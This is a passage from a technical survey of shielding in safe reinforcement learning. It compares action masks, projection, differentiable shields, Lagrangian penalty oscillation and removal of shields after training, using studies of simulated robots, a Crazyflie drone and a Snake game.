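with both distances taken in the direction of a. In the steering example, this again gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The generator mask has the policy choose a point z in a box and converts it with a matrix G that describes the shape of the safe set:

a′ = c + Gz.

This mask requires the safe set to be a zonotope, a convex shape that the formula can produce from a box. G must also have the same number of columns in every state. If the safe set has any other shape, the designer has to fit a zonotope inside it, which excludes some safe actions.

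The distributional mask sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero and scales up the rest, as a mask does for a list of actions. Scaling up requires an integral over the safe set, and Stolz and colleagues treat this integral as a constant when they update the policy. They say this may explain why training with the distributional mask converged slightly worse. Treating the integral as a constant resembles the mismatch that Yang and colleagues criticised in shields that make the policy choose again.

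They tested the masks with PPO on four tasks, using ten random seeds. In the Seeker task, a point had to reach a goal behind an obstacle. Two other tasks were to stabilise a quadrotor, one in two dimensions and one in three. In the last task, a simulated two-legged robot had to walk without exceeding a power limit, so the mask enforced a battery constraint instead of preventing a collision.

| | Seeker | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker |
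|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions permitted | 70% | 28% | 25% | 8% |
| PPO without a mask | −71 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 19 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −14 | −0.23 | −0.66 | Not tested |

Masking and replacement performed about equally on the quadrotors, but masking did much better on the other two tasks. The earlier result favoring replacement therefore doesn't hold in general. Based on the first three tasks, Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking has the advantage unless only a very small share of actions is permitted. The walker counts against that explanation, since it had the smallest share and one of the largest gains from masking. However, its permitted actions were the same in every state, which may make it easier to learn with masking.

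The comparison left out fallback controllers and off-policy algorithms. In the walker task, the unmasked learner also had to start again whenever it broke the power limit, which explains most of its failure. PPO without any power limit did slightly better than the ray mask, but almost always used more power than the limit allowed.

The masks also differ in computing time. On the walker, training with the generator mask took 1.6 times as long as ordinary PPO, compared with 2.5 times for replacement and 2.7 times for the ray mask. The distributional mask would have taken about 170 times as long, because it needs a random walk to draw each action.

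### Differentiable shields

TD3 and similar algorithms train two neural networks. The critic estimates the return that follows an action, and the actor, which is the policy, shifts its actions in the direction in which that estimate rises. The designer can treat the shield as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues did, so that the critic learns its effect from data. Alternatively, the shield can be the last layer of the actor. The critic then rates the executed action a′, and the algorithm works backwards through the shield with the chain rule:

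dq/da = dq/da′ · da′/da

where q is the critic's estimate. A shield is differentiable if the algorithm can calculate the last factor.

For projection in the steering example, that factor is 1 inside the safe range and 0 outside it. At 0.9 the product is zero, so the actor gets no information about which way to move. If the shield is in the environment, the critic has the same problem. Proposals of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 all lead to 0.4 and the same reward, so an accurate critic assigns the same value to every proposal in the unsafe range. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this effect "action aliasing". When actions have two dimensions, such as steering and acceleration, the effect is usually partial. If the shield limits only acceleration, the actor can still learn about steering, but if it limits both at once, the actor may learn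 nothing.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same wherever the shield is placed. For algorithms such as A2C, an on-policy relative of PPO, the two designs produce identical updates, so making the shield differentiable has no benefit. The updates can differ for deterministic policies like TD3's. In experiments, aliasing harmed the differentiable version more, likely because a learned critic is never perfectly flat and its errors can give the actor a gradient to follow in the other design.

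A squared correction penalty is designed to provide a slope. For a proposal of 0.9, which the shield corrects by 0.5, the penalty lowers the proposal's value at a rate of 2w × 0.5 = w per unit, which pushes the actor back towards the safe range. A constant penalty is the same at 0.5 and 0.9, so it gives no direction until the actor is close to the boundary. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier findings, including tests on real drones, that proportional penalties often beat constant ones. The penalty weights in the drone tests relate to the problem of smooth convergence.

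A correction penalty does not have to lower the best possible return, because a policy that directly proposes what the shield would have executed earns the same reward without a penalty. But random exploration can still trigger the penalty. If the best action is 0.4, exactly at the limit, and proposals vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.1, half of them will be over the limit. The squared penalty then averages 0.005w, and a constant penalty p averages 0.5p. A large constant penalty can therefore keep the policy well away from the limit, even though the best action is there.

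If the shield is inside the actor, a penalty in the reward can't fix the zero factor. Some designers add the distance between proposed and executed actions to the actor's objective. In an illustration by Markgraf and colleagues, this brought the policy only to the edge of the safe set. They propose training a second critic to predict future correction penalties from the proposed action, which has much the same effect as a reward penalty does when the shield is in the environment. With these remedies, differentiable shields matched or beat the alternative in a range of environments.

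*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the chain rule through the environment:

dr/da = (∂r/∂a′ + ∂r/∂s′ · ∂s′/∂a′) · ∂a′/∂a

where r is the reward and s′ the next state. This requires a simulator whose outcomes the algorithm can differentiate. The final factor is the same as before, so plain projection can still block the signal. A ray mask passes some of it on: in the steering example, its factor is 0.4 for every proposal.

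Projection can also be too slow if the shield has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) replaces that problem with a formula. It uses a learned safety margin h and treats it as a straight line near the proposed action. If h falls short of the required margin m, and g is the rate at which h changes with the action, the nearest acceptable action is

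a′ = a + g · (m − h) / |g|².

With a = 0.9, h = −0.25, m = 0 and g = −0.5, the result is 0.4. One version of the method computes g from a model of the machine, so a wrong model can make it correct actions in the wrong direction. Another learns the margin as a function of state and action from actual transitions. This version runs faster and depends less on the model, but its estimates become less certain if training deliberately varies the simulator's physics. Like other shields with a learned margin, neither version guarantees safety.

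### Choosing a method and a record

Most of this evidence comes from small simulated tasks. The original benchmark, the masking study and the comparison by Markgraf and colleagues also share an author, Matthias Althoff of the Technical University of Munich. The recommendations below are therefore starting points for a team's own tests. A penalty for interventions also needs monitoring, because an agent may learn to avoid them by giving up on the task.

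| Actions | Learning algorithm | What the shield can compute in time | Method to try first | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list | PPO or DQN with a masked version | A check of every action | Masking | Own action, which is also the executed one |
| A list | No masked version available | A check of every action | Random replacement | Own action with a penalty |
| Continuous | PPO | The whole safe set, if convex | Generator mask if its assumptions hold, otherwise ray mask | Own action |
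| Continuous | Any | One safe action | Replacement by a fallback | Own action with a penalty |
| Continuous | PPO | The nearest safe action | Projection | Own action with a squared penalty |
| Continuous | TD3 or SAC | The nearest safe action | Projection | Own action with a squared penalty, or the executed action |
| Continuous | TD3 or another deterministic policy | The nearest safe action and its derivative | Differentiable projection with a second critic for penalties | Executed action for the main critic, own action for the second |

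## Making training converge smoothly

Smooth convergence matters more on a physical machine than in a simulator, where a team can discard every policy except the last. A physical machine acts on every intermediate policy. If the corridor robot learns on a ward, for example, it makes each day's deliveries with the policy it has that day. Training may also stop early because a gearbox breaks or the budget runs out, leaving the team with whatever policy it has by then.

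Erratic training also makes approval difficult. A hospital approving a robot relies on tests of one version of its policy. If the policy alternates between safe and unsafe as training continues, those tests are poor evidence about later versions. Choosing the version with the best test score is of limited help, because when 50 versions vary at random, the best score is partly luck.

### Measuring smoothness

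Suppose a team evaluates the policy every 1,000 steps, and Jₖ is the return at evaluation k. The largest fall from the best return so far is

F = max over k of ( max over j ≤ k of Jⱼ − Jₖ ).

If the corridor robot scores 10, 35, 5 and 38, F is 30, although the final score is the best of the four.

The team should also plot the spread across random seeds, which determine the network's initial weights and the agent's exploratory choices. Five runs that end at 38, 37, 39, 36 and 5 average 31, which isn't close to any of the five results. A team that trains on hardware can often do only one run, and that run could end as low as the fifth.

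The natural safety curve to plot is the cumulative number of violations. Its slope is the current violation rate, so it should flatten as the agent learns. With a good shield, the curve is almost flat from the start, even if the policy has learned nothing. The intervention rate is then more informative because it falls as the policy learns to propose safe actions. It also falls if the robot stays at its charging point, so the team has to read it alongside the return.

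### Oscillating penalties in constrained learning

Constrained learning usually enforces its budget with a penalty that adjusts itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this multiplier, λ, as a learned price of violation. After each batch of experience, the algorithm sets

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d))

where C is the measured cost, d the budget and α a step size. The price goes up while the robot is over budget and down while it is under. The trouble is that the price responds to past costs, and the policy then takes time to respond to the price.

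Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, build on an older result that the policy and the multiplier together behave like a forced oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. Only the curvature of the reward and cost functions damps the motion. Suppose there is none, because both the corridor robot's return and its cost grow in proportion to its speed x. With suitable units,

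dx/dt = 1 − λ and dλ/dt = α(x − d), which gives d²x/dt² = −α(x − d).

The robot's speed oscillates like a spring without friction. When the robot has slowed to the permitted speed d, the penalty is at its peak, so the robot keeps slowing. It then speeds up again and overshoots d in the other direction. Each full cycle takes 2π/√α, or about 63 units of training time for α = 0.01. A smaller α makes the swings slower but doesn't damp them. The robot can meet the limit on average while half of its intermediate policies exceed it.

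Stooke and colleagues borrow a remedy from industrial control. They make the penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier) depend on the current excess cost and its rate of change as well as on the accumulated excess. In the example, adding K(x − d) to the penalty weight adds a friction term −K·dx/dt, and K = 0.2 is just enough to stop the oscillation.

Researchers are still proposing remedies for the oscillation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes estimating the disturbances acting on the cost and correcting for them, but tests this only in simulation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the oscillation gets worse when a neural network gives each state its own multiplier. Yu, Song and colleagues point out in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*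 (2026) that if the multiplier responds perfectly to a fixed policy, it jumps to its maximum whenever the cost is over budget and to zero whenever it is under. Adjusting the multiplier faster therefore can't by itself make it change smoothly.

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) compare their learned shield with a method that adjusts its penalty multiplier, using a simulated car task. The multiplier method had a violation rate of 0.044, with a standard error of 0.031 over five seeds. The shield reduced the rate to 0.004, with a standard error of the same size, but also reduced the return from 11.2 to 7.6. They think fluctuating penalties are the likely reason for the multiplier method's violations. A shield with a fixed correction penalty has no multiplier to oscillate, though it can disturb learning in other ways.

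### Flat signals, wrong records and chattering

Action aliasing occurs when the shield turns many proposed actions into the same executed action. On a training plot, the return levels off early while the intervention rate stays high. If PPO stores the executed actions instead of the ones it proposed, the shield can intervene more often as training continues.

Chattering occurs when the policy repeatedly chooses actions that would cross a limit and the shield blocks them. The corridor robot, following a slow walker, might alternate between speeding up and braking every half second. It never touches anyone, but the motion is inefficient, presumably wears out the drive and would alarm patients.

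Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measure chattering by how abruptly the commands u change:

√( Σ |uₖ − uₖ₋₁|² ) / δt

where δt is the length of a time step. If a drone receives 375 commands at 25 per second and its pitch command jumps by 0.1 radians every time, the result is about 48. With jumps of 0.01 radians, it is about 5. The figure grows with the length of the flight, so it can only compare flights of equal length and control rate. It also counts sharp manoeuvres that the task requires.

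The shield itself can reduce chattering. An ordinary predictive filter makes the smallest correction it can to the next action, even if this forces a large correction one step later. A multi-step filter predicts the policy's next M proposals and minimises the weighted sum of all M corrections, so it corrects earlier and more gently. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that M = 2 reduced chattering for every policy they tested and added little computation.

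### The Crazyflie study

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used a small quadrotor, the Crazyflie 2.0, to study three changes to training. The first filters actions during training, using a predictive filter that looks 20 steps ahead. The second adds a squared correction penalty, whose weight is now called α.

The third is to start every episode in a safe state. A random starting state may lie outside the safe set, for example if the drone is just inside the boundary and flying outwards at full speed. The program therefore draws a starting state, runs the filter's search for an escape route, and draws again if the search fails. This is easy in a simulator, but a real drone would have to fly to each starting state, so a safe reset on hardware would probably mean returning to a hover.

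In simulation, the drone had five seconds to fly a figure of eight. It earned up to 1 point at each of 250 steps, depending on how close it was to the path. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained PPO with every combination of the three changes, five times each, and tested the policies from 100 safe starting states with the filter on.

Filtering cut violations during training to nearly zero, especially when combined with safe resets. Safe resets clearly sped up convergence and raised the final return. The penalty reduced chattering and raised the return. Combining all three gave the highest return, the fastest convergence and the fewest violations, though two other combinations had less chattering.

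Policies trained with filtering and safe resets reached 80 per cent of their final return ten times faster than ordinary PPO, and they needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200. However, each step took about five times as long to compute, so reaching 200 in the simulator took about twice the computing time. On a real drone with 50 control steps per second, each step lasts 20 milliseconds. The filtered training step took 12 to 15 milliseconds, which fits within that interval, so training in fewer steps would also take less time.

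A second experiment varied the penalties. The unfiltered policies trained with a constant penalty for each violation, and the filtered policies trained with all three changes. Chattering is measured as defined above.

| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Chattering | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| Unfiltered, penalty 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 10.0 | 78.0% |
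| Unfiltered, penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| Unfiltered, penalty 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| Filtered, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| Filtered, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Filtered, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| Filtered, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

With the filter on, the best policy trained with it beat the best one trained without it by about 2 per cent. The standard deviations were around 14 points, so this is weak evidence that filtered training produces a better final policy. The evidence that it makes training smoother is much stronger. Even the fastest unfiltered version took seven times as long as the filtered version with α = 10 to reach 80 per cent of its final return. Unfiltered training also failed to converge when the violation penalty exceeded 1 or a violation ended the episode.

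A larger α always reduced chattering, but the return peaked at α = 1. Raising α from 1 to 10 halved the chattering and reduced the return by less than 2 per cent, which seems worthwhile for a physical machine. With the filter off, the policies lost most of their return at α = 1, while at α = 10 they kept their return on average, with a standard deviation of 50, but still broke the constraints.

For the real flights, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained new policies in a more detailed simulator with varied physics and added noise. Each policy then flew the physical drone five times with the filter active. The maximum return was 375.

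| Training | Return | Chattering | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, no penalty | 263.5 | 237.3 | 47.7% |
| Unfiltered, penalty 1 | 311.7 | 143.8 | 14.3% |
| Filtered, α = 0.1 | 314.2 | 234.8 | 11.9% |
| Filtered, α = 1 | 316.1 | 199.9 | 6.3% |
| Filtered, α = 10 | 305.5 | 154.0 | 2.7% |

Filtered training with α = 1 gave a return 20 per cent higher than unfiltered training without a penalty, but only 1.4 per cent higher than training with a plain violation penalty. The plain penalty also produced the smoothest flight. A team that can train in simulation might therefore get most of the benefit from a well-chosen penalty and use the filter only in flight.

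No learning took place on the physical drone, so the study doesn't show that a drone could learn in flight. The violations in training are a reason for caution, because they occurred in 2.7 per cent of steps, or more than once every two seconds at 25 steps per second. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also softened the constraints and, because of outliers, set the filter's allowance for model error at 0.0515, although the largest error they measured was 0.1267.

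### When the shield learns too

The proof that a perfect filter does not reduce performance assumes that the filter never changes. Many shields do change, because they learn during training which actions are dangerous. Suppose an early shield wrongly lets the corridor robot speed up near a blind corner, and the robot does so a few times without a collision. The learner records a high value for "speed up". The shield later learns to block the action, but if the learner stores only executed actions, nothing lowers the old value, and the policy keeps proposing to speed up.

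In RECREG, Goodall and Belardinelli train two policies at once, one for the task and one purely for safety. The shield estimates the risk of taking the proposed action and then following the safety policy, and hands control to the safety policy if the risk is too high. The learner moves its value estimate for the proposed action towards

r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) if the shield permits the action, and 0 if it doesn't.

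Suppose "speed up" has an old value of 30 and "hold speed" has a value of 25. With a step size of 0.1, the first rejection lowers the value of "speed up" to 27 and the second lowers it to 24.3, after which the policy prefers to hold its speed. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that storing the proposed action with its actual reward would not solve the problem. It would eventually correct the value, but the forbidden action would then have the same value as its replacement, so the policy would have no reason to stop proposing it.

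They prove that the task values converge, with probability 1, to those of the best policy that the correct shield permits. The conditions are demanding:

- The discount factor is below 1, and rewards are bounded and never negative. The corridor robot loses 1 point per step, so some safe actions could have negative values and look worse than a forbidden action valued at 0. A designer could use the lowest possible return in place of 0.
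- The step sizes add up to infinity but their squares don't. A step size of 1/n at the nth visit qualifies, whereas a constant 0.1 doesn't.
- The agent visits every combination of state and action infinitely often.
- Starting states are safe enough, any excessive risk shows up within a finite number of steps, and the risks allowed at each step add up to no more than the limit for the whole run. With a limit of 1 per cent over 60 steps, an equal division allows only 0.017 per cent per step.
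- The shield's verdict on each action eventually becomes correct and stays correct. Goodall and Belardinelli derive this from the other conditions, though a shield could go on changing its verdict on an action whose risk exactly equals the threshold.

The condition on visits conflicts with the purpose of a shield. The agent only has to propose dangerous actions if the shield is given the true probabilities, but it must carry them out repeatedly if the shield has to learn those probabilities. In the version that learns a transition model, the number of visits needed for each combination grows with (H/e)² · |S|, where H is the horizon, e the tolerated error and |S| the number of states. With H = 30, e = 0.01 and 1,000 states, this expression equals 9 billion, before a further logarithmic factor.

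Practical results were better than one would expect from such numbers, but uneven. The version that learns risks directly reached the required safety probability in five of nine small environments. In three others it missed by about 0.01, which may be chance. In the ninth, a small Pac-Man game, it achieved only 0.89 when 0.99 was required. The version with a learned transition model was safe in 98 per cent of episodes there but had a return of only 0.06. With a shield given the true probabilities, the safety probability was 0.997 and the return was 0.995, so most of the difficulty came from learning the shield.

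### Safety against data gathering

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The shield starts with no data and recalculates its probability intervals after every 1,000 episodes. Its default version assumes the worst case, as other robust shields do.

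Such a shield can't distinguish actions with unknown effects from those known to be dangerous, so it blocks both. The agent therefore never collects the data that would show which of the unknown actions are safe. Brorholt and colleagues found that agents restricted to permitted actions eventually stopped exploring once they had one acceptable route. In two of five simulated environments, this kept them from finding better routes.

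Their solution is to let exploratory actions bypass the shield. The agent explores on 5 per cent of steps, or about five unshielded random actions in a 100-step episode. That is reasonable in a simulator, but a hospital team should collect the missing data in an empty corridor instead. Brorholt and colleagues also suggest starting with an optimistic shield and tightening it later, but this would give the least protection when the policy is worst.

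Changing the shield during training also disturbs the return. In three environments, the return dropped after the first shield update at 1,000 episodes and then recovered. Before that update, every action looked unsafe, so the shield permitted only the least risky ones. The updated shield was very different, so the agent in effect had to learn a new environment.

Updating more often did not reliably help. The table gives the final policy's return and its share of unsafe episodes, averaged over 100 runs. The agent had to get past a predator in Antlion, avoid holes in Sinkholes, and collect checkpoints near a dangerous gravity well in Gravity.

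| Episodes between updates | Antlion | Sinkholes | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −10.7, 9.7% | 78.7, 5.4% | −2.3, 0.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.3, 4.5% | 57.1, 3.6% | 8.3, 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 6.1, 4.0% | 57.9, 3.6% | 12.9, 8.2% |

The shield's horizon mattered even more in a fourth environment, where the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding road with a small risk at each of 100 steps. The agent took the risky road when the horizon was 75 steps or fewer, making 40 per cent of episodes unsafe, but took the safe road when it was 100 or more, and no episodes were unsafe. More data would not have prevented the unsafe episodes, because the risk within the shorter horizons stayed below the threshold.

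### Diagnosing unstable training

Several of these problems can occur together, so a team should change one thing at a time and repeat the run with several seeds.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Return and violations rise and fall in regular waves | Oscillating multiplier | Make the price depend on the current excess cost and its rate of change |
| Return levels off while interventions stay frequent | Many proposals lead to the same executed action | A squared correction penalty |
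| Interventions become more frequent under PPO | The learner stores executed actions | Store the agent's own actions |
| Commands jump back and forth near a limit | Chattering | A larger correction penalty, or a filter that minimises several future corrections |
| Many episodes fail within the first few steps | Unsafe starting states | Safe resets |
| Return drops just after a shield update | The new shield permits different actions | Fewer updates, and no use of the new policy on people until the return recovers |
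| The policy keeps proposing an action that the shield used to permit | An outdated high value | Give rejected actions the lowest possible value |
| The agent stops reaching new states, and risk estimates stay wide | The shield blocks whatever it has no data on | Collect data in simulation or in an empty test area |

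## Deciding whether the shield stays on after training

A trained policy can run with or without its shield. The team should choose before training, because the choice affects how to train the agent. A shield that stays on needs sensors, computing power and maintenance for as long as the machine is in use, and a strict one keeps lowering the return. Without the shield, the policy has to handle danger on its own, and shielded training may have left it badly prepared.

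### Why a policy comes to depend on its shield

If a shield always blocks an unsafe action, the agent never receives the negative reward that would teach it to avoid that action. The agent may rate the action highly, because a neural network estimates the value of unfamiliar situations from similar ones. If the corridor robot has learned that speeding up in an empty corridor is worth 45 points and braking 38, it may rate speeding up at 44 with a nurse 2 metres ahead. If the shield masks unsafe actions, the robot can't choose to speed up there, so it never gets the experience that would correct the estimate. If the shield replaces the action instead, the robot learns that proposing "speed up" leads to a gentle stop. Proposing it is harmless as long as the shield stays on.

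The shielded robot also has no practice in the states beyond the shield's limit, so its first mistake without the shield puts it in a situation its policy wasn't trained for. A robot that trained without a shield has often been too close to someone and may have learned to brake hard or turn away.

Before removing the shield, a team can estimate how much the trained policy depends on it by running the policy with the shield on and counting interventions. If the shield intervenes twice per delivery, the policy alone would take about two unsafe actions per delivery, at least until the first one leads to a situation unfamiliar to the policy. A mask causes no visible interventions, so the team has to log which action the policy would have picked without it.

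### The Snake study

Könighofer and colleagues measured the effect of removing the shield in their two-player Snake game. A snake wins by eating all its apples before its rival does or by cutting the rival off. They rewarded one agent for risky play: 10 points for an apple, 100 for a win, −50 for a tie and −100 for a loss. Cutting off a rival requires getting dangerously close to it, and this agent had an incentive to take that risk.

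The agent trained for 270,000 steps in each of four setups. One had no shield, and one had an ordinary shield with a risk threshold of 0.01. The other two had "informed" shields, with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.5, which also gave the agent a reward of −100 for every action they blocked. This penalty lets the agent learn that an action is bad without crashing.

All three shielded versions earned more than the unshielded one during training. Each finished policy then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a shield set to 0.01.

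| Training | Mean reward, shield off | Mean reward, shield on | Cost of removal | Wins, off and on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 78.13 | 95.97 | 17.84 | 870, 913 |
| Shield, 0.01 | 39.06 | 93.26 | 54.20 | 698, 906 |
| Informed shield, 0.01 | 60.28 | 97.50 | 37.22 | 776, 919 |
| Informed shield, 0.5 | 45.05 | 96.89 | 51.84 | 741, 925 |

Testing without the shield lowered the ordinary shielded agent's score three times as much as it lowered the score of the agent trained without one. With the shield on, all four policies scored within about 4 points of each other. This gap could be due to chance, because an average over 1,000 games has a standard error of nearly 2 points and the table reports only one policy per setting.

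The penalties closed 54 per cent of the gap between shielded and unshielded training at the threshold of 0.01, but only 15 per cent at 0.5. A shield set to 0.5 penalises only actions that will probably end in a collision, so the agent is penalised far less often. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that even the stricter setting fell short because the informed shield penalises actions that could lead to a collision later. An unshielded agent loses points for the move that causes the collision, which may be an easier connection to learn. The size of the penalty may be another reason, since at a threshold of 0.01 the agent loses the same 100 points for a 2 per cent risk as for a certain crash.

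Könighofer and colleagues also trained a more cautious agent, which got no reward for cutting off its rival. Training with the strict informed shield clearly reduced this agent's collisions once the shield was removed, but the policies that were safest without a shield were still those trained without one. They conclude that a policy needs a shield in use, even if it trained without one. The best policy running without a shield still failed to win 130 of its 1,000 games.

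### Fading the shield out

Carr, Junges and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022, published at AAAI 2023). They used six grid tasks in which the agent sees only part of its situation. In one, a rover with a noisy position reading must cross a grid without running out of energy, and in another, the agent must escape a faster robot.

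The learner used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, and trained for 5,000 episodes. In some runs, the shield switched off abruptly after 1,000 episodes. In others, it faded out from that point, applying with a probability p that fell from 1 to 0. The table gives the number of violations, counting at most one per episode and averaging over the six tasks.

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
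|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off abruptly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

Both ways of removing the shield worked when judged by return. After the abrupt switch-off, agents still earned more than agents that had never had a shield, and after fading they did about as well as agents that kept it. But the abrupt switch-off did much worse on violations. The first 1,000 episodes had none, so all 1,867 fell in the remaining 4,000, a rate of 47 per cent. Carr and colleagues write in their abstract that the agents remain safe after initial shielded learning, which is roughly true of fading but plainly untrue of the abrupt switch-off. The count of 27 violations for fading also makes it look somewhat safer than it is, because the shield was still blocking some actions for part of that time.

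The two studies probably disagree mainly because Carr and colleagues let their agents keep learning after removing the shield. An agent that took an unsafe action then received the negative reward the shield had previously spared it, and could adjust. Könighofer and colleagues tested finished policies that could no longer learn from a crash.

The unshielded agents were also much weaker in the grid tasks, where rewards are rare. In a maze of traps, an unshielded agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps on average, while a shielded one survived and reached the exit after about 47. In another task, an unshielded agent learned to stay in a corner where nothing could catch it and averaged −100, although the best possible result was 991. The shield helped agents find the reward, and they retained the route afterwards. In Snake, by contrast, an agent finds apples easily and can learn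 from collisions how to avoid them. The agents in the fading experiment also had a state estimator, a program that lists every state consistent with the agent's observations and presumably made danger easier to recognise.

Fading still exposes the machine to its own mistakes. If the policy proposes k unsafe actions per trip and the shield works with probability p each time, the machine carries out about

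k(1 − p)

of them. A corridor robot that proposes two per trip would carry out one in every ten trips at p = 0.95. To keep this to one in 100 trips, the team would have to hold p at 0.995. Once the policy proposes only one in 50 trips, p can fall to 0.5. It makes sense, then, to lower p only as the intervention rate falls, rather than on a fixed timetable. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) makes a similar suggestion, to lift the shield gradually as the agent's own policy becomes safe.

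*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020) avoids the random gaps in protection. An artificial teacher moves the agent through a series of stages, each with its own safeguard. Each safeguard is enough on its own to keep the agent safe, so the teacher can replace a restrictive one with a looser one without leaving the agent unprotected during training.

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) uses the opposite schedule, phasing the shield in gradually. The shield relies on a learned world model, which is inaccurate at first and would make the shield block harmless exploration. This schedule suits a simulator, but it would leave a real robot without protection when its policy is at its worst.

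### Penalties that worked better

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) found that penalties helped much more than in the Snake study. They trained a simulated point robot to reach a goal among obstacles, using a control barrier function as the filter. Their penalty grows with how badly the proposed action breaks the barrier condition and how much the filter has to change the action. They then tested the policies in 1,000 random environments.

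| Training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

Without the penalty, a policy trained with the filter performed worse once the filter was removed than a policy trained with no protection. With the penalty, removing the filter lowered performance by 6.3 percentage points instead of 60.1, and performance with the filter on was not visibly worse.

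The graded penalty may explain part of the difference from Snake, because the agent can learn from it which way to improve. The tasks also differ. This filter acts on movement towards a nearby obstacle, while the Snake shield may block a turn many steps before any collision.

With the filter off, a policy trained with the penalty alone did about as well as one trained with both the penalty and the filter, so most of the benefit came from the penalty. Training with the filter as well helped when random disturbances pushed the robot about. The policy trained with both then succeeded in 91.7 per cent of environments, and the penalty-only policy in 87.6 per cent. The 92.7 per cent success rate with the filter off also means a 7.3 per cent failure rate, seven times the rate with the filter on.

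Yang, Werner and colleagues ran a physical humanoid robot without a run-time filter. They argue that noisy estimates of the robot's position make such a filter hard to use, and that a policy can learn to act safely on noisy readings.

Their experiment did not test an ordinary policy with a filter added after training. Pranger and Könighofer's 2026 paper reports only training curves, with no test after the shield is removed. The 2024 drone simulation by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested all four combinations of training and testing with and without the filter. With a large penalty for corrections, the policy kept its return when the filter was removed, but not its safety.

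### Four plans

| Plan | What it protects | What it risks | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | People and equipment, in training and in use | A policy that is helpless if the shield fails, and a lasting loss of return if the shield is too strict | A violation in use is unacceptable and the machine can run the shield fast enough |
| On in training only | People and equipment while the agent learns | Unsafe proposals go straight to the motors | Violations in use are cheap, and the bare policy has passed its own tests |
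| On at deployment only | People and equipment in use | Violations in training, and a policy that works against the shield | The team trains in a good simulator or already has a policy |
| Faded out | Early training | Violations during the fade and afterwards | The shield is stricter than necessary, violations are tolerable and the agent can keep learning |

If the shield stays on after training, the policy's dependence on it does no harm as long as the shield works, and the policy can even take advantage of it. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), an agent learns how to control a machine and how long to wait before sending the next command. With a shield, it needed between 1.27 and 1.84 times fewer control steps per episode than without one, because the shield made long waits safe. Reward shaping could not replace the shield. *Turning Safety into Competence* calls it critical to keep the same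 filter after training, since the policy learns to cooperate with that filter. The theorem in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* also assumes that the filter stays the same.

Some designers change the shield after training. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) learns its safety model from data and proposes a stricter shield for permanent use that treats any action with unknown consequences as a violation. During training, that shield would stop the agent from exploring. In the Snake study, the policy trained at a threshold of 0.5 did well behind a shield set to 0.01, so a stricter replacement doesn't necessarily reduce performance much, but the team should test the policy with the new shield.

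*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) uses a pre-shield during training and a post-shield afterwards. It compares three rules for how the post-shield replaces unsafe actions: minimise interventions, minimise cost, or follow the agent's ratings. If the agent always takes its highest-rated permitted action, the last rule keeps its behaviour the same as under the pre-shield.

The best reason to use a shield only in training is that the machine can't run it afterward, perhaps because its computer is too slow or the shield relied on cameras fixed to the walls of the training hall. Carr and colleagues add that a policy without a shield may be simpler to verify formally. Training should always include a graded correction penalty if the shield will be removed, because the filter-only policy did so badly in *CBF-RL*. Removing the shield is hard to justify for the corridor robot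 on a busy ward.

**Shield only at deployment.** A team that can let its robot crash in simulation may see no need for a shield until the robot works around people. Jin and colleagues add their shield at deployment and warn that it can force the agent into safe but poor behaviour. The Snake results are encouraging because the agent trained without a shield scored 95.97 once one was added.

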